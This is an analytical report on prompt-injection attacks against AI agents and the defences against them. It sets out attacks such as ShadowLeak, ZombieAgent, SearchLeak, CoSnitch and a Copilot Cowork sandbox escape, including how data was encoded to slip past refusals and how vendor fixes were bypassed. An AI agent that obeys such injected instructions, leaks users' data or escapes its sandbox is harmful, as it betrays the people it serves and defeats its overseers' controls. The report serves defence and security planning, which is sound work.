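Some vendors now use adaptive attackers in their own tests. In one of Anthropic's tests, an attacker that combined several known techniques succeeded 1% of the time, which PYMNTS describes as a meaningful risk. Such tests are harder to pass than those with a fixed set of attacks, but they still cover only the techniques the vendor's attacker can find.

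### What repeated attempts add up to

An attacker who fails with one email can send another. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1% per attempt, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds.

To keep the chance of a break-in below 1% over 100 independent attempts, a vendor would need to hold the attacker's success rate to about 0.01% per attempt. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 trials with no successful attacks.

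Attempts in real tests are not independent, and the formula usually predicts too many successes:

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
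| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The figure for Opus 4.6 with safeguards on was 57.1% after 200 attempts.

The formula gives too high a figure because a success rate is an average over easy and hard targets. If each attempt works 10% of the time in one of a test's ten scenarios and never works in the other nine, the average is 1%. After 100 attempts on each, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded in the weak scenario and in none of the others, so the overall rate is 10%, not the 63% the formula predicts. Similarly, if an email's injected text works on one employee's agent, it will probably work on many other copies of that agent, so sending it to 100 employees is not equivalent to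 making 100 independent attempts.

Adaptation, by contrast, raises the success rate above the rate for independent attempts, because the attacker learns from each failure. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment, the fixed emails worked 0.67% of the time. At that rate, 45 independent attempts, the most the experiment allowed, would have a 26% chance of at least one success. The measured rate with adaptation was 96.7%. A vendor that publishes only a single-attempt rate from a fixed test therefore tells customers little about their risk from a persistent attacker.

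### Will agents always fall for some attacks?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that better training and filters cannot stop every attack of this kind. They draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which whether sharing information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what it contains and the conditions under which it is shared. An attacker who deceives the agent about one of these can make a harmful action look appropriate.

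Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The approval may be real, in which case the agent should pay, or an attacker may have invented it. If the agent has no way to check, it can't tell the two cases apart, so it must pay with the same probability, *q*, in both. It then wrongly refuses genuine requests with probability 1 − *q* and pays the attacker with probability *q*, so the two error rates always add up to 1. An agent that pays 90% of the time refuses 10% of genuine requests and pays 90% of fake ones. More training can move *q* up or down but can't reduce both errors.

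The reasoning is sound, but it covers only cases that the agent can't tell apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof doesn't establish that such cases will always exist, because that depends on what the agent can verify. If the agent can look up the approval in the company's expense system or ask the department head, it can tell the two cases apart. Either check causes a delay, and asking the department head also makes the agent less independent. An employee who handles refunds by email faces the same problem and can make the same checks.

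The argument also doesn't show how often the problem will arise, which depends on the action. A sales agent hardly ever has a good reason to email a password to a stranger, so a rule against it would block very few legitimate requests. A rule against changing the delivery address on an order would block legitimate requests every week. The paper's title fits requests like the address change much better than requests like the password email.

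Clearer instructions from the user also help prevent some mistakes when nobody is attacking. In another of their tests, a colleague's email asked for both an internal task that the user had authorised and a message to an outsider that she had not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that external messages needed her approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

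## Limits on what an agent can do

Training and filters aim to stop a model from following an attacker's instructions. Other defences limit the harm if it does follow them. Suppose a hostile email causes the sales agent to try to send the customer list to a stranger. The mail server could refuse the stranger's address, the agent product could require the representative's approval before sending, or an administrator might already have switched off outside mail. None of these measures depends on anyone recognising the email as an attack.

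| Defence | What it checks | Which software enforces it | Useful work it prevents | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked destinations | The address of an outgoing request | The browser, mail server or web tool | Loading pages and images from unlisted sites | A permitted site passes the data on |
| Restricted network | Whether a program may open a connection | A sandbox or firewall | Downloads and live lookups | A service outside the sandbox makes the request |
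| Disabled features | Whether a feature is switched on | The agent product | Everything the feature does | Another feature or application offers a way out |
| Human approval | One proposed action | The agent product or the receiving service | Work while nobody is there to answer | Someone switches it off, forges it or approves without reading |
| Tracking untrusted data | Where each value came from | The program that runs the agent's tool calls | Tasks whose next step depends on outside text | The record of a value's origin gets lost, or no rule covers the action |

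### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Blocking images from unlisted sites in the browser doesn't help when an agent running on the vendor's servers opens a web page. In 2025 the security firm Radware, which sells protection for agents, used this gap to attack ChatGPT's Deep Research. This agent spends up to half an hour reading web pages and connected accounts before writing a report.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack in which an email contained hidden instructions to find an employee's name and home address in the mailbox and add them to the URL of a supposed staff directory. When the user asked for research on that day's mail, the agent read the instructions and opened the URL. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's company could not see or block it. OpenAI restricted the sites from which ChatGPT could load images, but Radware found no comparable limit on the pages this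 agent could open.

The agent refused Radware's plain requests and would not put readable personal data in a web address. Radware then told it to encode the data first, claiming this was for security. As a result, the software that opened the page received only a string that looked meaningless. Radware reports a 100% success rate but doesn't say how many times it ran the attack.

OpenAI repaired the flaw in early August 2025, about seven weeks after Radware reported it. By late September, when Radware reported its next attack, ChatGPT could open only web addresses it had been given, without changing them. This prevented the agent from adding stolen text to an attacker's address. It would also have prevented some harmless tasks, such as building a search link from a customer's name.

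Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains how the firm got around the rule. The attacker's email supplied 36 ready-made addresses, one for each letter and digit. ChatGPT spelled out the stolen data by opening these addresses unchanged, and the attacker's server recorded which ones it opened. Each request conveyed one character, or about five bits, so a nine-letter name took nine requests.

ZombieAgent defeated the rule that OpenAI had added to stop attacks like ShadowLeak, so it was a true bypass of a fix. Radware's report mentions only "previous attacks" and doesn't name ShadowLeak, but it does name the web tool that ShadowLeak used. KBI.Media's *Radware Reveals ZombieAgent Zero-Click Vulnerability Enabling Silent AI Agent Takeover*, a reposted Radware press release, says that ZombieAgent builds on ShadowLeak.

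ZombieAgent also got around a second restriction. To keep hostile email from planting false memories, ChatGPT could not use its memory in a chat after it had used a connector. The restriction still allowed the reverse order, which Radware exploited. A file shared by the user planted a memory that told ChatGPT to read the attacker's email before answering each message. In later chats, ChatGPT read that memory first and then used the mail connector.

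OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December, 81 days after the report. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, OpenAI restricted which links from emails the agent may open. This is a weak source because it is an aggregator's summary. If the summary is right, OpenAI switched from checking whether an address had changed to checking where it came from and where it led, which would be harder to get around with a list of prepared links.

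### Did Microsoft's Copilot repairs last?

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in May 2025. Over the next 15 months, the security firm Varonis published three more ways to steal data through Copilot products. Its reports don't show that any of the three bypassed an earlier fix.

| Flaw | Product | How the attacker's text got in | How the data got out | Relation to earlier repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email | An image request passed on by Teams | First of the four |
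| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | A link containing a prompt | Copilot's own web requests | New flaw in a different product |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | A link containing a prompt | An image request passed on by Bing | New flaw that combined two known weaknesses |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | A link containing a prompt that ran automatically | Copilot's own web requests | Reported before Microsoft repaired Reprompt |

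**Reprompt.** A link to Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, could include a prompt that Copilot ran in the victim's session when she clicked the link. Copilot had a safeguard that removed sensitive data from web requests, but Varonis' *Reprompt* reports that it worked only on the first request. When the researchers told Copilot to do everything twice, the second request carried the data. Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product in which EchoLeak was repaired, so it could not have bypassed that repair.

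Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) reports that the same type of link worked in Enterprise Search, which searches a company's mail, meetings and files. The researchers had expected stronger protection in a business product. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any image code in Copilot's answer into plain text, but it acted only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it, so it requested the image before the safeguard acted.

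The browser's content security policy would have blocked a request to the attacker's website, but it allowed requests to Bing. Bing's image search fetches a picture from any address it receives, so it passed the data on to the attacker. In the demonstration, the data was the subject line of an email, which can contain a login code. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft labelled the flaw critical but scored it only 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

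EchoLeak had sent data out through a Teams service that also fetched outside addresses. If Microsoft's repair closed only that service, SearchLeak used another service with the same weakness rather than bypassing the repair. To prevent further cases, Microsoft would have to check every domain on its list for services that fetch addresses on request, as Varonis recommends.

**CoSnitch.** By the time of this attack, Copilot Personal normally waited for the user to press Enter before running a prompt contained in a link. When Varonis' researchers asked Copilot why the prompt could not run automatically, it mentioned an undocumented setting that made the prompt do so. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), a link with this setting could make Copilot search connected services such as Gmail and send what it found to an outside server. The researchers also planted false memories in Copilot through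 web pages that the user asked it to summarise.

Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025. Microsoft patched Reprompt in January 2026, according to BeyondMachines' *Reprompt*, so the researchers can't have designed CoSnitch to get around that patch. Microsoft patched CoSnitch on 18 August 2026, 230 to 260 days after the report, which is longer than any repair of known length in the earlier cases. The United Nations University (UNU) gives the flaw's severity score as 8.8.

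The three Varonis findings therefore suggest that Microsoft repaired one product or service while the same weakness remained in another. They provide little evidence about whether the individual repairs hold. A vendor has to replace a faulty rule after a bypass like ZombieAgent, but after SearchLeak it has to look for the same fault elsewhere.

### The Copilot Cowork sandbox

Network restrictions apply to every program in an isolated environment and every web address it tries to reach. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, for example, a developer can switch off internet access or allow only listed domains and certain types of request. An agent without internet access can't download a software package or look up current documentation.

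A sandbox can leak data through even one permitted route to the outside. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an isolated agent that is allowed to send email, which lets an attacker send out data in a plausible message. The sandbox checks whether the program may use the mail server, but not whether the user wanted that message sent.

In August 2026 Microsoft closed a less obvious route out of Copilot Cowork. In the attack described in PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*, a user uploaded a skill she had found online and asked Cowork to use it to compare two documents. The skill contained a script that compared them and also started the attack. Cowork ran the script in a sandbox without internet access.

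A service outside the sandbox copied files in and out, for example to give the user a finished document. It had internet access and accepted a web address for each file. The script used it to download a file of commands from the attacker's server into the sandbox's storage, then ran them. The commands could use Cowork's connections to read mail, SharePoint files and chat history. The script sent the results back by including them in the web address of the next file it requested.

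The script checked for new commands every couple of seconds, so the attacker could look at one result before deciding what to take next. Pressing the stop button ended the agent's turn but not the script. The attacker no longer needed the model to follow instructions, because ordinary code was calling the tools.

Microsoft confirmed that it had fixed the problem 56 days after PromptArmor's report. The attack bypassed a restriction in Cowork's original design, and PromptArmor does not link that restriction to any earlier fix. The attack resembles ChatMate, which also escaped a Copilot sandbox through a service outside it.

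### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

A vendor can avoid checking individual requests by turning off the feature that makes them. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that does this, for ChatGPT in February 2026 and extended it to personal and small-business accounts in June. Fixed rules turn the features off, so the model can't use them even if an email contains instructions to do so. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the setting as intended for a small group of users with high security needs, such as executives.

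In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages and sends no live requests to the sites, which removes the route that ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent used. It may not show images in ordinary answers, and it can't download files for analysis. Deep Research and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites, don't work. Users can't let code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, connect to the network.

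These limits make ChatGPT considerably less useful. An employee can't rely on it for today's price on a supplier's website, because the stored page may be old or missing. She also can't have it fill in a web form or spend half an hour researching a customer.

Whether a company can enforce Lockdown Mode depends on its type of account. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, administrators of managed workspaces can assign employees to a Lockdown Mode role. Only someone with authority over the workspace can then lift the restrictions. On personal accounts and self-serve Business accounts, which companies set up without OpenAI's sales staff, users turn the mode on themselves and can turn it off for a single chat. A small company with a self-serve account therefore has to rely on its employees to leave the mode on.

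In managed workspaces, the mode doesn't automatically switch off connected applications. Administrators choose which applications and actions remain available. OpenAI advises against any action in an untrusted application, and against write actions in a trusted one if an attacker might see the result. The sales agent's replies to strangers are write actions that an attacker might see. If an administrator allows them, a hijacked agent could mail out the customer list even with web browsing disabled.

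Lockdown Mode also doesn't affect memory or file uploads in ChatGPT, or network access in Codex. OpenAI says that an injected instruction in a stored web page or uploaded file "could still affect the behavior or accuracy of a response". For instance, hidden text in a supplier's invoice might cause ChatGPT to give a finance clerk the wrong bank details. No data would leave the company, but the clerk might pay the attacker. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee that the mode prevents all data theft, because applications, combinations of features and new techniques may still let data out.

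### Approval by a person

Many products let an agent propose an action but require a person to approve it. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), coding agents typically ask before they run a terminal command, open a file outside the current project or delete something. The sales agent could ask before sending each email, but then it couldn't send any overnight.

An approval requirement gives little protection if the agent can turn it off. In the AgentForger attack, the attacker's prompt turned off approvals for Outlook before the forged agent ran. Forging an approval has the same effect. Google's Agent Development Kit accepted forged approvals from anyone who could write to a session's history, so no person had to agree. In both cases, the attacker could change the record the software checked to see whether it had permission.

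*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) sets out stricter conditions for human approval. A separate program should hold the proposed action and ask for approval through a channel the agent can't read or forge. Only an authorised person should be able to answer, and the approval should cover the exact action being held. Otherwise, an agent could get approval to send a quotation to a customer and then change the recipient. If the program can't confirm the agent's identity or apply its rules, it should refuse the action. The paper's experiments did not test human approval.

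Even when a person really does approve each action, she can miss the harm if she sees only one step at a time. For example, the sales agent might ask to copy a price list into a folder and later ask to share that folder with a customer. Each request looks normal, but together they give the customer other companies' prices. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that a full log wouldn't solve this, because the reviewer would still have to connect the steps herself. It proposes a Cumulative Consent Ledger, which tracks where the data came from and shows what workflow the next action would complete. Here, the ledger would warn the representative that sharing the folder would disclose the price list.

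Frequent requests can also weaken human approval, because people who approve many harmless actions may stop reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue. An attacker can make this worse by causing the agent to ask repeatedly. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) examined the effect in a simulation. In one setup, a reviewer had to approve actions that the agent's rules allowed but that untrusted data had influenced. This reduced the success rate of the remaining attacks from 23.1% to 8.7%, but produced 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task. At that rate, if the sales agent handled 40 enquiries a day, the representative would receive about 23 requests.

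Which actions required approval mattered more than the number of approval requests. Asking only about severe actions added no protection because fixed rules already blocked every severe action an attacker could trigger. Raising the severity threshold for approval while keeping the check on untrusted data cut requests by a third with no increase in harm.

Fatigue and floods of requests both increased the harm in the simulation. But the researchers set in advance how quickly the simulated reviewers would tire, so the experiment shows how fatigue would affect this defence but not how many requests a real employee can answer carefully in a day.

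### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

The simulation's reviewer had to know which actions untrusted data had influenced. Software can track this by labeling each value with its source. If the agent uses a stranger's email to write a summary, the summary gets the email's label. Before a tool runs, a program checks the labels on the values the tool will receive. This method is called taint tracking or, more broadly, information-flow control.

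CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines such labels with two language models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the work is divided. A privileged model reads only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, then writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts or summarises information from the untrusted content but can't call tools. An interpreter, the software that runs the plan, stores the quarantined model's answers as labelled values and makes the tool calls.

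Suppose a user asks for a summary of all job applicants to go to Julie on Slack. An applicant has added text to the database asking for a copy to go to an outside email address. CaMeL would handle the request in these steps:

1. The privileged model writes a plan with three operations: read the applicant records, summarise them and send the summary to Julie. It has not seen the records.
2. The interpreter reads the database and labels the result as untrusted.
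3. The quarantined model reads the records, including the attacker's request, and returns a summary. It has no email tool, so it can't send the copy.
4. The interpreter checks whether the rules allow this data to go to Julie. If they do, it sends the message. The plan has no step for sending email, so nothing goes to the attacker.

The attacker could still make the summary false, for instance by getting the quarantined model to praise one applicant. Untrusted data can sometimes also redirect a planned action. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the plan looks up Bob's email address in a Slack channel and sends him a message. Someone who can write in the channel could supply another address without adding a step to the plan. A rule against sending messages to recipients named in untrusted text would prevent this, but would also block the message if the address were correct.

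CaMeL applies such rules only when it reaches the tool call. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks every possible path through the plan before anything runs. It can reject a plan that sends a message to an untrusted recipient and send it back to the privileged model for correction. This avoids having to undo a half-finished task, but the check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

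### When one CaMeL agent instructs another

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested the applicant request in a system of three agents. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for the records, had them summarised and told a notification agent to send the summary to Julie. The attack succeeded even though all three agents used CaMeL with GPT-5.2.

The first two agents followed their original plans. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its instruction to the notification agent. The untrusted text lost its label when it passed between agents, so the notification agent treated the whole instruction as coming from its user. Its privileged model read the attacker's request and added a step to email the outside address.

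The researchers' new design, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The notification agent's privileged model receives an instruction to send the supplied content to the supplied recipient, while the summary is passed as a labelled value that the model can't read. The interpreter blocks the call if any part of the instruction depends on a tool's output. Without that check, the coordinating agent could repeat the same mistake.

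The team tested both designs with five models, using 949 combinations of a task and an attack for each model. The tests used no rules about where data could go, so they measured only whether attackers could change the agents' actions.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
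| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

Zero successes in 949 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. The design is a stronger reason for confidence than the count, because the privileged models never receive text derived from a tool. Untrusted data can still determine which of several planned steps an agent takes, such as whether the agent treats an email as a complaint, but it can't add a new step.

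### The cost in completed tasks

On a separate set of 112 professional tasks without attacks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. The drops were smaller for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, at 13.4 points with CaMeL and a further 0.85 with Multi-CaMeL.

For those two models, that looks like a poor tradeoff. Agents would fail about 14 more tasks in every 100 to stop attacks that succeeded at most 1.5% of the time. But the attacks came from an existing collection, and nobody adapted them to these models. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that adapted attacks can succeed far more often. CaMeL's separation doesn't depend on the attacker's wording, so its advantage should be greater against a persistent attacker. CaMeL makes most sense for agents that can cause large losses,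 such as those that make payments.

Some tasks fail because the privileged model has to write its plan before it sees any data. The plan depends on what each tool's output will look like, so the researchers had to add this information to every tool description. The model also can't add a step based on a document's contents. If a customer writes to the sales agent about a delivery problem that the plan doesn't cover, the agent can't add a step to look up the carrier.

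Other designs try to recover some of this lost work. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, which also labels data but can hide untrusted text from the model or reveal it as needed. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in its test collection and, using OpenAI's o1 model, completed 16% more tasks than a basic agent. When the researchers turned off the rules, the extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3%, and attacks succeeded again because the labels gave no protection on their own. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* adds that existing tracking methods can slow agents considerably.

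*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent that can use an untrusted value after a separate check. A typical successful task needed about two of these checks. In one test, a user asked the agent to copy a software address from a Reddit thread and download the program. The thread gave a fake address with a small misspelling in the owner's name. The check caught the misspelling because the model knew the real address, and the agent downloaded the real program. A false address for a little-known supplier would be harder to catch, since the model would have nothing to compare it with.

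Millstone and colleagues' system controls what the agent can read as well as what it can do. A program between the agent and the company's applications removes forbidden records and fields before the agent receives an answer. The researchers work for Redpanda, which runs a production version of the system. In a simulated Jira and ServiceNow environment, the rate of protected-data leaks or forbidden actions fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of requests that agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, partly because some of the requests fulfilled without the system had involved breaking the rules. The share of tasks completed both safely and usefully rose by 21.8 percentage points. In four cases, an agent's answer still contained a protected value, which the agent had inferred from information it was allowed to see.

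## How responsibility is divided between vendor and customer

Many of the limits described above work only if someone at the customer company turns them on. Suppose the sales agent sends the wholesaler's customer list to a stranger. The vendor could have prevented the leak by training the model better, the employee who built the agent could have prevented it by keeping approvals on, and the administrator could have prevented it by blocking mail to unknown addresses. That doesn't settle which of them had agreed to prevent it or who will pay for the damage.

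### Who can prevent a failure

The table shows who controls what in a hosted agent. It is based mainly on OpenAI's workspace agents, and other products differ in detail. The builder is the employee who sets up an agent for colleagues. In a small company, the builder may also be the administrator.

| | Vendor | Administrator | Agent builder | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Trains the model and runs filters | Can't change the training | Picks a model and writes the agent's instructions | Words the request |
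| Hosted software | Repairs it | Can only stop using the feature | No control | No control |
| Defaults | Sets them | Changes some for the whole company | Changes some for one agent | Little control |
| Connectors | Builds or lists them | Decides which applications and actions are available | Attaches the available ones | Signs in, if the agent uses her account |
| Permissions | Decides what access a connector requests | Grants or refuses it, and limits accounts in the connected application | Chooses between the user's account and a shared one | Shares files and may consent to access |
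| Approvals | Provides the approval step | Can switch off an action altogether | Decides which actions need approval | Answers the requests |
| Logs | Records events and makes them available | Collects and reviews them | Sees usage figures | Reports odd behaviour |
| Token revocation | Can cancel tokens for many customers at once, as Salesloft and Salesforce did for Drift | Revokes tokens in the connected application | Disconnects shared accounts | Disconnects her own account |

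Several parties can leave an agent with more access than it needs. The vendor may design a connector that requests broad access, the administrator may approve the request, and the builder may attach a personal account whose owner can open too many shared folders. Any of them could narrow the agent's access, but each may assume that someone else has done it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, recommends tailoring security guidance for each party to the layers it directly controls.

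### How OpenAI divides control of workspace agents

At launch, workspace agents were off for Enterprise customers until an administrator enabled them. According to OpenAI, administrators can separately decide who may use agents, build them, publish them in the company's directory, and publish them with connections that all users share. OpenAI advises administrators to give the last permission only to employees who understand the risk, because a shared connection may let colleagues act through the builder's account.

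Administrators also decide which applications agents can use and what agents can do in them. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) says that administrators can limit the values in a request across the whole workspace. Builders can set such limits for a single agent, for example by allowing mail only to addresses at one domain. That would suit an agent that sends reports to colleagues, but not the sales agent, which has to answer customers whose addresses nobody knows in advance.

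These limits restrict the requests an agent sends to a connector, but not the data the connector returns. In OpenAI's example, a builder stops an agent from searching mail for the word "confidential", but the agent can still receive a message containing that word through another search. Limiting recipients therefore protects more reliably than banning search terms. OpenAI's software generates each rule from the builder's description in ordinary language, so the builder has to check that the rule does what they intended.

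Builders can also change the default that makes an agent ask for approval. For some applications, they can switch it to "Never ask" or require approval only for certain actions. Neither of OpenAI's two documents describes a setting that lets an administrator keep approvals on for every agent. An administrator can instead make an action unavailable or restrict its values for the whole workspace.

A safe default protects customers whose builders never look at the settings, but not if an attacker can change it. The AgentForger attack did this by having the Builder turn approvals off. A workspace-wide limit should protect better against such an attack, provided the Builder can't change it.

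In its launch announcement, OpenAI tells customers that they "stay in control" because they choose an agent's tools, data, actions and approvals. That is a fair description of the settings, but the victim of AgentForger chose none of them, and her administrator could not fix the web page that accepted the attacker's prompt.

### Defaults in other vendors' products

Administrators must do more to secure Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, because it uses the employee's account and can reach everything colleagues have ever shared with that employee. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) calls Cowork safe for enterprise use only if administrators explicitly configure it. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI products and benefits from such warnings, but most of the controls it recommends are Microsoft's own.

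One setting limits a SharePoint site to a named group of employees, and another keeps the site's content out of Copilot's searches. Blocking downloads protects less, since Copilot can still read a file and use it in an answer. Administrators can also ask site owners to review who has access to their sites, for up to 100 sites at a time.

Microsoft checks plugins in its application store, but not the skills that employees write or upload. PromptArmor quotes Microsoft's warning that "custom skills created by users aren't validated by Microsoft." Anyone who can write to an employee's OneDrive folder can add a skill, and Cowork may then use it in every later session. PromptArmor recommends that employees submit each skill to an administrator for approval, and that companies forbid employees to choose "Don't ask again" when Cowork requests permission. It names no setting that enforces either rule,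 so both depend on employees following them.

Google's Agent Development Kit requires developers to specify which tool calls need approval, the opposite of OpenAI's default. This is partly because it is a toolkit and not a finished product. AWS likewise considers customers responsible for what they build with its Strands toolkit. After the PipeLeak attack, Salesforce reportedly said that its agents would ask for confirmation by default before email actions.

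### What a contract adds

Security documents describe how a product works, but a customer who wants compensation after a failure usually has to rely on the contract. A warranty is a promise about the service. A liability limit caps what one party can recover from the other. An indemnity is one party's agreement to cover the other's costs from certain claims. A vendor's indemnity for copyright claims, for example, would not normally cover losses from a hijacked agent sending a customer list to a competitor.

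OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* explains that the company marks certain network features and offers them as optional early access, outside the "standard representations and warranties" that apply to its generally available services. These features, such as network access for the coding agent Codex, carry risks that the industry has not yet fully addressed, most commonly prompt injection.

The label gives customers a useful warning, before they turn on a feature, that OpenAI considers its risk higher. It doesn't include an attack success rate or an estimate of possible losses, so administrators can't tell how much higher the risk is. The exclusion doesn't settle every question of liability, because other parts of the contract and the law may still apply.

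Copilot Cowork relies largely on Anthropic's Claude models, and PromptArmor explains that Anthropic processes data as Microsoft's subprocessor under Microsoft's product terms and data protection agreement. If a Claude model followed an injected instruction, a customer would therefore look first to its contract with Microsoft. PromptArmor also warns that this processing happens outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment on where it handles European customers' data. Administrators can turn off the Anthropic models for everyone or allow them only for certain users.

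A liability limit can matter more than fault in determining who bears a loss. Suppose the wholesaler pays $50,000 a year for an agent, the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, and a leak costs $400,000. Even if the vendor admits it broke the contract, the wholesaler bears $350,000 of the loss unless an exception to the limit applies.

Before approving an agent, the administrator should ask the company's lawyers whether the contract treats the agent's actions as the customer's own, whether the liability limit covers leaked data, and whether early-access features have different terms.

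### Who bears the loss

People harmed by a company's agent will usually turn to that company first. For example, if a wholesaler's sales agent reveals a customer's negotiated prices to a competitor, the customer has a contract with the wholesaler but probably none with the agent's vendor. The law firm Mallesons says that organisations in Australia will in many cases be liable for what their agents do or fail to do. It cites consumer protection, contract, privacy and negligence law, and says the risk is greater where agents deal with customers or handle personal information. This is a general view of Australian law, and the result in a particular case would depend on the facts.

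Customers have to do some of the work after a breach, whatever a court decides about liability. After the Salesloft Drift thefts, for example, Cloudflare had to replace its exposed tokens and inform its own customers immediately, although the attacker had entered through Salesloft's systems. It might later recover some of the cost.

### Must customers control their own permissions?

The argument for making customers responsible is that they know what access their agents need. The wholesaler knows that its agent needs 300 files to answer enquiries, while the vendor sees only an account that can open 40,000. No fix by the vendor would remove the agent's access to the other 39,700. The Frontier Model Forum adds that the more trust and permissions a user grants an agent, the more damage its failure can do.

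Aim Labs, the research group of the firm that found EchoLeak, objected in 2025 that vendors leave customers with a risk they lack the tools to manage. EchoLeak supports the objection. A company using Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2025 couldn't change Microsoft's injection filter, correct its link filter or close the Teams service that passed on the data. It could have turned Copilot off but had no specific reason to, because Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone published it. Limiting the files and mail that Copilot could search would have reduced the loss but not prevented the attack.

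The two arguments mostly concern different failures. Only Microsoft could repair EchoLeak, while only the wholesaler can judge which of its files the sales agent needs. But the argument for customer control holds only if the vendor offers a narrower permission to choose. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes how users of the GitHub MCP server granted its tools blanket access to their private and public code repositories. Malicious or compromised tools could then copy private code into a public repository. The NSA attributes this to a lack of fine-grained controls.

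If a product let the administrator grant access to a single repository and the administrator approved all of them, the administrator is responsible for the broad access. If the product offered only all or nothing, the vendor shares the responsibility, although the administrator could still have refused the connection. The same reasoning applies to the messages Copilot Cowork sends to its own user without approval, because PromptArmor found no setting that would let a customer change this behavior.

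### Approving an agent

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends assigning responsibilities before an agent starts work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, a company should know who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. For the sales agent, the administrator could proceed as follows:

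1. **Decide whether the job needs an agent.** A fixed program could send the same price list to every new enquiry, and it would not follow instructions in a stranger's email.
2. **Name the people responsible.** At least two people should be able to stop the agent, since one may be on holiday when it starts sending strange messages.
3. **List the data and actions the task requires.** The administrator then creates a service account that can open only those files, or narrows the representative's account if the agent has to use it.
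4. **Enable only the necessary connectors and actions.** OpenAI also advises administrators to decide whether new actions in a connected application become available automatically or wait for review. Otherwise, a connector approved for reading could later gain a way to send.
5. **Set approvals and limits.** Sending mail to a new address should need approval. If the builder can turn that off, the administrator should check the setting again after each change to the agent.
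6. **Test the logs and the stop control.** The administrator runs a harmless task, finds every step in the log, then suspends the agent and measures how long it takes to stop.
7. **Start with a small group and set a review date.** The review should remove access the agent hasn't used, and the agent itself if nobody needs it any more.

The review guards against a problem described in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In its example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, mail and contracts, and checks those permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to trust the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, the attacker's actions look like a trusted agent's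 usual work, which delays detection.

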